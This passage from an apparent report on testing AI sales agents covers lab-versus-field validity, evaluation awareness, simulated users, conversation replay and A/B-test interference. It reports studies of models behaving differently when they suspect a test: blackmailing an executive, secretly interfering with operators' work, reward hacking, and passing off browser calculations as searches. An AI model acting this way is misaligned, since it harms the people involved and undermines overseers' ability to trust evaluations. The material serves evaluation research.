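List (2006), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, had already run linked experiments of this kind with people who buy and sell sports cards. Dealers played the sellers and their customers the buyers. In one version of the gift exchange game, the lowest quality cost the seller $4 and was worth $6 to the buyer, while the highest cost $50 and was worth $80, so the highest quality created a surplus of $30 instead of $2. But the buyer had already committed to a price, so a seller who cared only about money would always supply the lowest quality.

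List then made the laboratory more like the market. He added market language to the instructions, and later had dealers sell real cards face to face. Finally, he sent buyers to a card show to offer dealers $20 or $65 for a card of a certain quality. The dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. Untrained buyers can't easily judge a card's condition, so List had every card graded professionally afterwards.

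| Setting | Observations | Did sellers give better quality for a higher price? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, abstract game (three versions) | 25, 25 and 27 | Yes |
| Laboratory, market language | 32 | Yes |
| Laboratory, real cards sold face to face | 60 | Yes |
| Card show, real cards | 100 | Local dealers only |
| Card show, tickets, no grading service | 60 | No |
| Card show, tickets, grading announced | 54 | Local dealers only |
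| Card show, tickets, grading available | 36 | Local dealers only |

Local dealers, unlike the others, were likely to meet the buyer again. This suggests that they gave better value to protect their reputations, but they might simply have been kinder people. List's experiments with collectable tickets helped to separate these explanations. Until 2003 no company graded tickets, so a buyer couldn't prove that a dealer had overcharged. During that time, local dealers gave no better value than the others. They began to reward higher offers only after a company announced that it would start grading. If kindness had been the reason, they should have rewarded higher offers before the announcement too.

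Dealers might also have been bad at judging tickets before the grading company taught them how. List found that local dealers had changed their behaviour after the announcement in April but before the grading criteria were published in June, which makes this less likely.

The pattern fits the condition for honesty in the bicycle sale, which depends on q, the chance that a lie becomes known, and δ, the chance of another deal. Without grading, q is close to zero, so even a dealer who expects to return has no reason to be honest. Grading raises q, but a dealer who will never meet the buyer again still has no reason to be honest, because δ is near zero. Both q and δ are high enough only when a local dealer sells something that a grader can check.

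The samples are small, and the first 25 laboratory observations come from five dealers and five buyers who played five rounds. Still, the study partly supports both sides of the debate. Using realistic goods and wording in the laboratory had little effect on the dealers' behaviour and didn't make it match their behaviour at the card show. But those laboratory sessions left out reputation, which mattered most at the card show. A laboratory game with repeated dealing and inspection might have predicted the dealers' behaviour much better.

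Other comparisons also found less cooperation in the field. Levitt and List describe students who were reluctant to impose costs on one another in a laboratory version of a shared meal, while diners from the same student population were not reluctant to do so in a real restaurant. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest reported in 2012 that recreational fishermen didn't catch fewer fish, although doing so would have raised their group's earnings. They attributed the difference from laboratory results to the activity of fishing, and ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory setting as causes.

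### Do cooperative players cooperate elsewhere?

List's results concern average cooperation. Even if people cooperate less on average outside the laboratory, those who cooperate most in laboratory games might still cooperate most in the field. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested this with 363 participants at the London School of Economics in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), later published in *Management Science*.

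Each participant came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they answered questions about how often they had helped others. On the second, they played seven games, including dictator, trust and public goods games, each for sums of around £10. On the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant asked them to help carry two boxes, lend him a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Each person faced only one request, and each request had between 44 and 73 usable responses.

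Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated eight decisions in the games with behaviour in the five field situations and with a combined measure of all donations. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce two or three. People who sent more money in the trust game gave more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54, but the researchers thought this was probably a fluke. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that one of the 40 correlations in the published version was significant, and that none remained so after correction for the number of tests.

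A study of this size can miss weak relationships. If the true correlation between a game and a field act were 0.2, a test with 55 people would detect it only about three times in ten. Half of the game decisions were also each made by only half of the participants. But if all 40 true correlations were 0.2, about nine tests should still have been significant. The results therefore make a general link of that strength unlikely, though the study could have missed correlations of around 0.1. Responses to some requests also varied too little to be easily predicted from the games, since 88 per cent of people agreed to carry the boxes.

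Earlier studies of the same question are less discouraging. Of the 26 that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify, seven found significant correlations, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. According to LSE, about a third of the reported correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce far fewer if researchers had reported every test, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that researchers are more likely to submit positive results and journals are more likely to publish them.

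Two of the seven positive studies concern shared resources, like the tennis courts. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied Ethiopian groups that manage forests together. Groups with more members who cooperated if others did had better-managed forests. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used equipment that let more young animals escape. In later work on dishonesty, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) reported that people who dodged fares on public transport were also more likely to cheat in a game.

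### Changing the conditions instead of comparing people

Camerer's claim has better support when researchers ask whether a change in conditions has similar effects in the laboratory and the field. Coppock and Green (2015) reanalysed 21 pairs of parallel laboratory and field experiments, including List's, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the sizes of the laboratory and field effects. Changes with larger effects in the laboratory usually had larger effects in the field too.

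Greg Mitchell found a similar pattern in a larger set of results, 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Lab and field results agreed closely overall, but about 30 effects ran in the opposite direction in the field (Association for Psychological Science, *Do great results in the lab hold up in the field*). The correlation was 0.89 for occupational psychology and 0.53 for social psychology, according to The Psychologist. Only two of the 71 occupational effects changed direction, while effects in social psychology were nearly ten times as likely to do so. One possible reason is that social psychologists report more small effects, which can change direction more easily. Cooperation between strangers is closer to social psychology, so 0.53 is probably the better guide here.

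Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone who relied on the laboratory figures would expect twice the actual benefit. Coppock and Green also warn that researchers choose lab-field pairs ad hoc and report results selectively, either of which could distort the correlation. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, which includes a response to Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that economists need many more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest before drawing strong conclusions.

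### Why some comparisons agree

How closely the game resembles the field behaviour probably explains part of the difference. Players in a public goods game need to show restraint, much as fishers do at sea, while dividing £10 with an anonymous student has little in common with lending a stranger a phone. But researchers often judge similarity after they have seen the result. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can easily think of an analogy if they find a correlation, and can say that the game was never about that behaviour if they don't.

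Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals to see which real situations researchers expected the games to represent. Only 34 of the papers named any setting, and together they named 46 different ones. Three of the 34 mentioned negotiations, and seven mentioned charity. None of the eight that used trust games mentioned charity. This is a further reason to doubt the London study's single significant correlation, although eight papers are too few to establish what experts expect.

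Predicting groups is also easier than predicting individuals, because averaging cancels out much of the variation between people. If a share ρ of the variation in players' scores lies between groups, and researchers test k members of each group, the reliability of a group's average is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0.1, one member's score has a reliability of only 0.1 as a measure of the group, but the average of 15 members has a reliability of about 0.6. A study of forest groups can therefore find a relationship that would be almost undetectable in a study of individual villagers. Such a finding doesn't show that a game can identify which villager will cut down too many trees.

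Measurement noise weakens observed correlations further. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in a game and generosity in life is 0.5, the game has a reliability of 0.5, and a single request for money has a reliability of 0.2. Researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.16.

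In the London study, the field measure was probably noisier than the laboratory measures. Two thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, and six were above 0.4, so players were fairly consistent within the laboratory. In the field, each player received only one request, and the answer could depend on whether they were late for a train. A study that recorded many acts by the same person might find a stronger relationship between laboratory and field behaviour.

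Noise matters less in Coppock and Green's comparison because each effect is an average over many people. They originally estimated that removing noise would raise their ordinary correlation from 0.64 to 0.80. *Errata*, an undated notice of corrections to their paper, revises these figures to 0.65 and 0.73 because the original calculation overestimated the noise. Noise does not explain the remaining differences between laboratory and field.

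Some laboratory results also fail in the field because they were never reliable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat studies behind 274 positive claims, of which 151 (55 per cent) held up. These attempts tested replication in general and didn't compare laboratories with the field. Results can also depend on small design choices. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites work by Huber and colleagues, who randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs that all addressed whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A tester could therefore get contradictory results from two reasonable versions of the same negotiation.

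In the same paper, List argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities and that researchers need both. So if their results differ, something about the setting affects the outcome, but both results can still be right.

### What testers of agents can use

The results from human experiments don't show how an AI agent will behave. Levitt and List's model describes people who feel guilt, want money and care what an experimenter thinks. An agent may respond to signs that it is in a test, but nobody can infer the direction or size of that response from people's choices in a dictator game. Testers can use the factors in the model as a list of things to vary.

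The evidence from human studies applies more directly to the users than to the agents. The user decides what to tell the agent about the gears, whether to ask it to lie, and whether to accept the deal. In a study with small stakes and a researcher watching, users might ask for more honesty than they would in a private sale.

Testers also need to decide what they want laboratory results to predict. They may want to know whether the models that mislead least in the laboratory also mislead least in a marketplace. Running each model thousands of times can remove almost all the noise from its laboratory score, but testers will still have few models to compare. With eight models, the number in PRESENT, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. It may be more practical to test whether an instruction to disclose faults reduces deception in both settings, because each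 can supply many sales with and without the instruction. It is still unclear whether such effects carry over for agents as often as they do for people.

In either case, the laboratory task should involve the same decision that agents face in the field. If the concern is that agents stay silent about faults, a game about dividing €100 is a poor test. The stakes should also match, including who loses money if the agent misleads someone. Testers also need to reproduce the effects of reputation, as List's dealers show. The bicycle's seller should face the same ratings as in the real marketplace, the same chance of meeting the buyer again and the same chance that the bicycle will be inspected. To find out which of these matters, testers can add them one at a time, as List did, and include sales where inspection is impossible.

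Testers should write down their prediction from the laboratory results before they collect field data. For example, they might predict that the disclosure instruction will reduce the share of sales with a hidden fault from 20 to 10 per cent. If the share in the field falls only from 40 to 35 per cent, the prediction was right about the direction but wrong about the initial level and the size of the effect. The marketplace would still have some reason to adopt the instruction, but it would have to plan for far more misled buyers than the testers predicted.

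## Why an AI agent may act differently in a test and in use

If an agent hides faults in 4 per cent of laboratory sales and 9 per cent of real ones, it may be behaving the same way in both but meeting more counterparties of the kind it tends to mislead in real use. It may also have recognised the laboratory sales as tests, worked there for scripted users who briefed it differently from any real seller, or run with different tools and instructions. Testers can correct for a different mix of counterparties with simple arithmetic. The other three causes are harder to correct for because they change what the agent does in the same sale.

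### Detecting evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, and examining or altering its internal state.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. It assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

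Asking a model whether a conversation is a test has several weaknesses. The question itself can make the model suspect a test. This doesn't affect AUROC if it raises every score equally, but it does if it raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than others. A model could also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The answer can also depend on the wording. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind the tasks in two benchmarks, it classed almost none as tests, but when they asked about the tasks' origin, it classed about nine in ten as tests. The result also depends on which model wrote the transcript. Every judge thought conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use, so a tester comparing two agents could mistake a difference in style for a difference in awareness.

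Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how often a model recognises a test unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The reasoning a model writes before it acts gives a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. The two limits can be very far apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied three measures to conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The scheming tests in the table check whether a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it raises its score without doing the task as intended.

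| Conversations | Model calls them a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

About one in 80 of the reward-hacking transcripts contains an explicit statement of suspicion, so a tester who relied on such statements would conclude that few runs aroused suspicion. When asked, however, GPT-5.2 identified every run as a test. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-like questions. A scripted bicycle sale probably has its own signs, such as a counterparty who never makes a typo.

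Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs that the model distinguishes tests from real use, instead of relying on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't establish that the distinction affects behaviour, which researchers can check by suppressing the internal pattern and running the test again.

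Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. Suppressing awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had little effect on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a similar result for that model, with little change in deception.

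These increases have two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it treats the situation as real use. Or, as Anthropic suggests, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppression also reduced Opus 4.6's written comments about being in a test more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have removed only part of the effect. A marketplace that tests another company's agent usually can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internals.

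### What agents do when they suspect a test

In 2025 the best-known evidence suggested that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. The researchers told it to decide first whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test 64.8 per cent of the time and real 21.4 per cent, and reached no view in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5 per cent of those where it called it a test.

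These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Later results are less consistent. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of the paper's own scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly interfered with its operators' work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

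OpenAI found the opposite of the 2025 pattern when it compared a safety test with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied whether programming agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks. All six models did so less often in the test than in comparable real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and that the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

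The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly inferred that it was about warnings, they respected the warnings 61.3 per cent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, the rate was 22.8 per cent, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Announcing that a test was under way made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers controlled what the models were told. The comparison with real use is weaker, because the test and real situations matched only approximately.

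A small experiment suggests that newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1's use fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so further tests may find a smaller effect.

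Developers now regularly report signs that their models are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

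An agent that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily be more honest. If it is selling a bicycle with faulty gears, it might think the test is of its honesty and mention the fault, or think the test is of its bargaining skill and hide it. The tester can run the same sale with no notice, with a notice that it is a test, and with notices that name honesty or bargaining as the objective. If the share of sales in which the agent hides the fault barely changes, its awareness of being tested is less of a worry. If the share changes a lot, the laboratory figure depends on beliefs about testing that the agent may not have in a real marketplace.

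### Scripted users and counterparties

A language model that plays a user has to write believable messages, and its behaviour across many runs has to vary as people's does. Andric (2026) tested this in *Diversity Without Fidelity* with negotiations about trading rules and emergency power cuts. Five agents had 15 turns to agree, and an authority decided whatever they left open. When the agents had no structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

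People don't fail this consistently. Andric points out that American negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency bargains with affected parties over a new rule, reaches full consensus in about a third of cases. The comparison is rough because the simulated negotiations weren't modelled on particular real ones. The agents also lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority, so holding out might have been rational. But simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules.

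The transcripts could look convincing even when the outcomes were implausible. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V3.2 softened its positions in 93 per cent of the 15 power-cut negotiations and never followed the same path twice, yet all of them ended without agreement. Having agents keep brief notes on concessions and open issues produced the opposite problem. With notes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, which Andric also considers implausible. An agent tested against either version would face counterparties that almost never settle or almost always do.

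Andric's study had no human participants, so it can't measure how much simulated users differ from real ones in the same task. It also doesn't test whether simulated users state their wishes more explicitly, though they probably do if their scripts give them exact limits. Andric reviews other studies that compare models with people, and their results are mixed. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training that made models more capable also made the spread of their answers less like people's, while Guiomar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in one setting. Both studies looked at single answers, but briefing a negotiating agent takes several messages.

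Testers can make the comparison on a small scale, for example by asking 50 people to brief an agent about something they really want to sell, then counting how many state a lowest price, contradict themselves or forget to mention a fault. If simulated sellers almost always state a lowest price and only half of the real ones do, the tester needs to change the script. Pan and colleagues found that agents behave differently when they have someone to consult, so an unrealistic user can change an agent's conduct as well as the deal. It can also help the agent recognise that it is being tested. For four of six models, one of the most useful questions for spotting a test was whether an exchange had the spontaneous phrasing and informal tone of a natural conversation.

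### The product around the model

Andric's notes are a form of memory, and they had an effect when agents wrote them but not when agents were given the same notes ready-made. So a tester who wants to reproduce a product's memory has to copy how that memory works as well as what it contains.

An agent's instructions can affect its behaviour just as much. In another version of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Adding three lines to its instructions, one of which forbade using personal affairs as leverage, reduced this to 37 per cent. An operator can make a laboratory result out of date by adding or removing such a line unannounced.

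Tools are harder to copy in a test because they depend on things outside the conversation. A selling agent might check a calendar, look up similar listings or send a payment request, and any of these can fail or return something unexpected. If the tester simulates the tools, mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that this can happen even in tests based on real conversations, and that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

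The product also changes after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor. Changes to OpenAI's own instructions may explain some of this variation. Testers should record the model version, instructions, tools and date of every run, and repeat the same set of sales at intervals to detect changes.

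### A different mix of counterparties

Developers often fill their tests with difficult cases. OpenAI states in its system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, that it built some of its tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average use. A negotiation test can instead be easier than real use if most of its scripted counterparties are polite and honest.

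If testers know how often each kind of counterparty occurs in use, they can reweight their results:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here D is the expected rate of defection in use, wₖ is the share of dealings in use that are with counterparties of kind k, and dₖ is the agent's rate of defection with that kind in the test. Suppose an agent defects in 2 per cent of sales with honest counterparties and 20 per cent of sales with hostile ones. If 90 per cent of sales in the test are with honest counterparties and the rest are with hostile ones, the overall rate in the test is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. If 60 per cent of sales in the marketplace are with honest counterparties, the expected rate there is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 per cent, even though the agent defects at the same rate with each kind as it did in the test.

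The test doesn't need the same mix as the marketplace, and copying it may be wasteful. In 1,000 test sales with the 90/10 mix, only 100 involve hostile counterparties, and the estimate of 9.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. An even split would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points with the same number of sales. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest measuring rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

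The mix of counterparties in the marketplace won't stay fixed. If buyers' agents learn that a seller's agent gives way under threats, more of them will make threats. If the share of hostile counterparties rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected defection rate rises from 9.2 to 12.8 per cent. Buyers may also invent a tactic that the test never included, and the formula can't supply a rate for it. The mix may also depend on the agent, since honest buyers can avoid a product with a bad reputation. Testers therefore can't assume that the mix they measure before a launch will hold afterwards.

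The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way with a given kind of counterparty in the test and in use. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80 per cent of laboratory sales with hostile counterparties, but in only 10 per cent of those in the marketplace. The table shows two such agents. Both defect in 20 per cent of laboratory sales with hostile counterparties and in 2 per cent of sales with honest ones, the latter whether or not they suspect a test.

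| | Defection with hostile counterparties if it suspects a test | If it doesn't | Rate with hostile counterparties in use | Overall rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More careful when suspicious** | 10% | 60% | 55% | 23.2% |
| **Less careful when suspicious** | 24% | 4% | 6% | 3.6% |

Reweighting predicts 9.2 per cent for both agents, which is far too low for the first and far too high for the second. The first agent resembles Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail experiment, and the second resembles OpenAI's models when they encounter warnings.

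### Replaying real conversations

A test built from real conversations starts with the mix of situations found in real use and contains fewer signs that it is a test. OpenAI calls such tests production evaluations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers use the rates to forecast the model's behaviour after release. Once the model is in use, the same graders measure the real rates.

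The researchers applied this method to several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

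When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult test prompts. An automated search of replayed conversations would also have revealed a new problem with GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

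Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude forecast can get their order roughly right and correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than repeating the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, which are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast.

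The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the same calculator trick. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate. This is encouraging because testers can improve a copy of the product more easily than they can predict what users will do next.

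Replayed conversations are also close to real ones in how often a model takes them for tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, against 5.4 per cent of real ones. But the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, so this doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written its earlier messages. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even when a different model rewrites the last nine messages.

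Agents are also harder to test because their actions have effects. An unreleased agent that replays a past sale can't be allowed to send a real payment request. One way around this is to have another model imitate the tools, as Williams and colleagues did for about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair at first chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

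OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers also lack the private conversations it depends on. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A marketplace has its own records of negotiations, which should suit its purposes better than either set of chats.

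Even perfect records can't show how a counterparty would have answered a message it never received. Suppose a seller's agent once asked €230 for a bicycle, and the buyer replied, "Fine, if you deliver it." A tester then replays the conversation with a new agent, which asks €245 and mentions that the gears slip. The recorded reply doesn't apply, because the buyer never saw that message. The tester can judge whether the new message is honest, but not whether the buyer would have paid, haggled or left. The records also don't contain the user's answer to any question that the old agent never asked.

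OpenAI's method stops after one reply, because its researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more replies in early experiments. One reply may be enough for counting disallowed content in chats, but defection often takes several messages. An agent might promise on Monday to hold a bicycle for a buyer, then sell it to someone else on Wednesday. If the replay begins on Wednesday, the old agent has already made the promise, so the test only shows whether the new agent keeps a promise made by another. If it begins on Monday, the tester has to invent everything the buyer says in between, as in a test with a scripted counterparty.

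## Randomising when users affect one another

In a live trial, real counterparties answer the new agent's messages, so the tester doesn't have to invent their replies. The usual method is a randomised comparison, or A/B test, in which a marketplace gives a new agent to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang reports that eBay typically picks part of its traffic by cookie or user ID, shows it a new feature, and assumes that customers don't affect one another. That assumption fails when the customers are bargaining with each other.

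### What the ordinary comparison assumes

Statisticians describe a randomised comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Let Yᵢ(1) be what user i would gain with the new agent, and Yᵢ(0) what the same user would gain with the old one. The upgrade's effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, because the user makes each deal with only one agent. But if a coin toss decides who gets the upgrade, the two groups are alike on average. The upgraded users' average gain then estimates the average of Yᵢ(1), the other users' average gain estimates the average of Yᵢ(0), and the difference estimates the average effect.

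Yᵢ(1) is a single number only if user i's outcome doesn't depend on which agents the other users have. If there is interference, the outcome is Yᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), where each w is 1 if that user has the new agent and 0 if they have the old one. With only 40 users, each person has more than a trillion potential outcomes. An experimenter can't estimate anything useful about them without assuming something about who affects whom.

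### A gain that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose users meet in random pairs to divide $20, and only the two agents in a pair affect the result. Each user then has four potential outcomes.

| | Other user has the old agent | Other user has the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| **User has the old agent** | $10 | $8 |
| **User has the new agent** | $12 | $10 |

A marketplace upgrades half of its users at random. In a large market, each user meets an upgraded user about half the time. Upgraded users get $12 per deal against users without the upgrade and $10 against each other, so they average $11. The others get $8 against upgraded users and $10 against each other, so they average $9. The test shows a gain of $2 per deal, but when the marketplace upgrades everybody, each user gets $10, the same as before the test.

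The $2 is the direct effect, which is what a user gains from an upgrade when nobody else's agent changes. Users without the upgrade received $9 instead of the $10 they would have received if nobody had upgraded, a spillover of −$1. The total effect is the difference between what users receive when everyone has the new agent and when nobody does, which is $10 − $10 = $0.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model that separates these effects. Leaving out random variation, it is

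Y = α + βZ + γρ.

Z is 1 if the user has the new agent and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of the people around the user who have it. In the $20 game, α is 10, β is 2 and γ is −2, so the total effect, β + γ, is 0. Users with and without the new agent in the same market face the same ρ, so comparing them measures β but not γ. Adding more users only brings the estimate closer to $2, not to the total effect of $0.

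*Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (Imai, 2019) shows that the ordinary difference in averages is still an unbiased estimate of the average direct effect. The $2 can therefore help a user decide whether to pay for the upgrade, but a marketplace deciding what to give everyone needs the total effect.

In this game, the tester could discover the problem by recording what both people in each pair received. An upgraded user and one who isn't upgraded receive 12 + 8 = $20 in total, the same as two users with old agents. The tester could also compare pairs where both users were upgraded with pairs where neither was, and would find no difference. This works because the pairs are random and nobody outside a pair affects its result. In a real marketplace, buyers choose between sellers, so the person who loses may never appear in the same transcript as the person who gains.

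### When the upgrade makes everyone worse off

The bicycle sale shows how interference can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose the old agent is candid and the new one misleads, and the payoffs are the same as before. Each user gets €60 if both agents are candid and €30 if both mislead. If only one agent misleads, its user gets €80 and the other user gets €20.

If half of the users are randomly given the misleading agent, those users gain an average of (80 + 30)/2 = €55, while users with candid agents gain an average of (60 + 20)/2 = €40. The test therefore shows a €15 advantage for the misleading agent. But giving it to everyone would reduce each user's gain from €60 to €30.

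This can also happen when nobody lies. In *Price Experimentation*, Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023) derive conditions under which an ordinary test of a price change gets the sign of the effect wrong, so a company that followed the result would lower its profits. The conditions depend on price elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to prices.

A biased estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If the true total effect were $1 and the test showed $2, the marketplace would probably launch the agent either way. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have studied the bias much more than its influence on decisions.

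Laboratory tests of AI agents can also leave the total effect unknown. In the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, only one side ever had an active user. The 13.7 per cent gain is therefore a direct effect, and it could shrink or vanish if both sides had active users. Likewise, Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the losses of a user who is the only one with a weak agent.

Laboratory testers can easily close this gap by running all four combinations, as in the $20 table. In two of these, both sides use the same agent, and comparing those two gives the total effect for isolated pairs. For simulated markets with more than two traders, testers also need to run different mixtures of agents. Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, included markets in which some users had a stronger model than others.

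### How large the bias is in practice

Blake and Coey (2014), in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, analysed a marketing experiment in which eBay emailed some of its users. They found that ignoring interference between users exaggerated the emails' effect. Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, give the size of this error as a factor of two.

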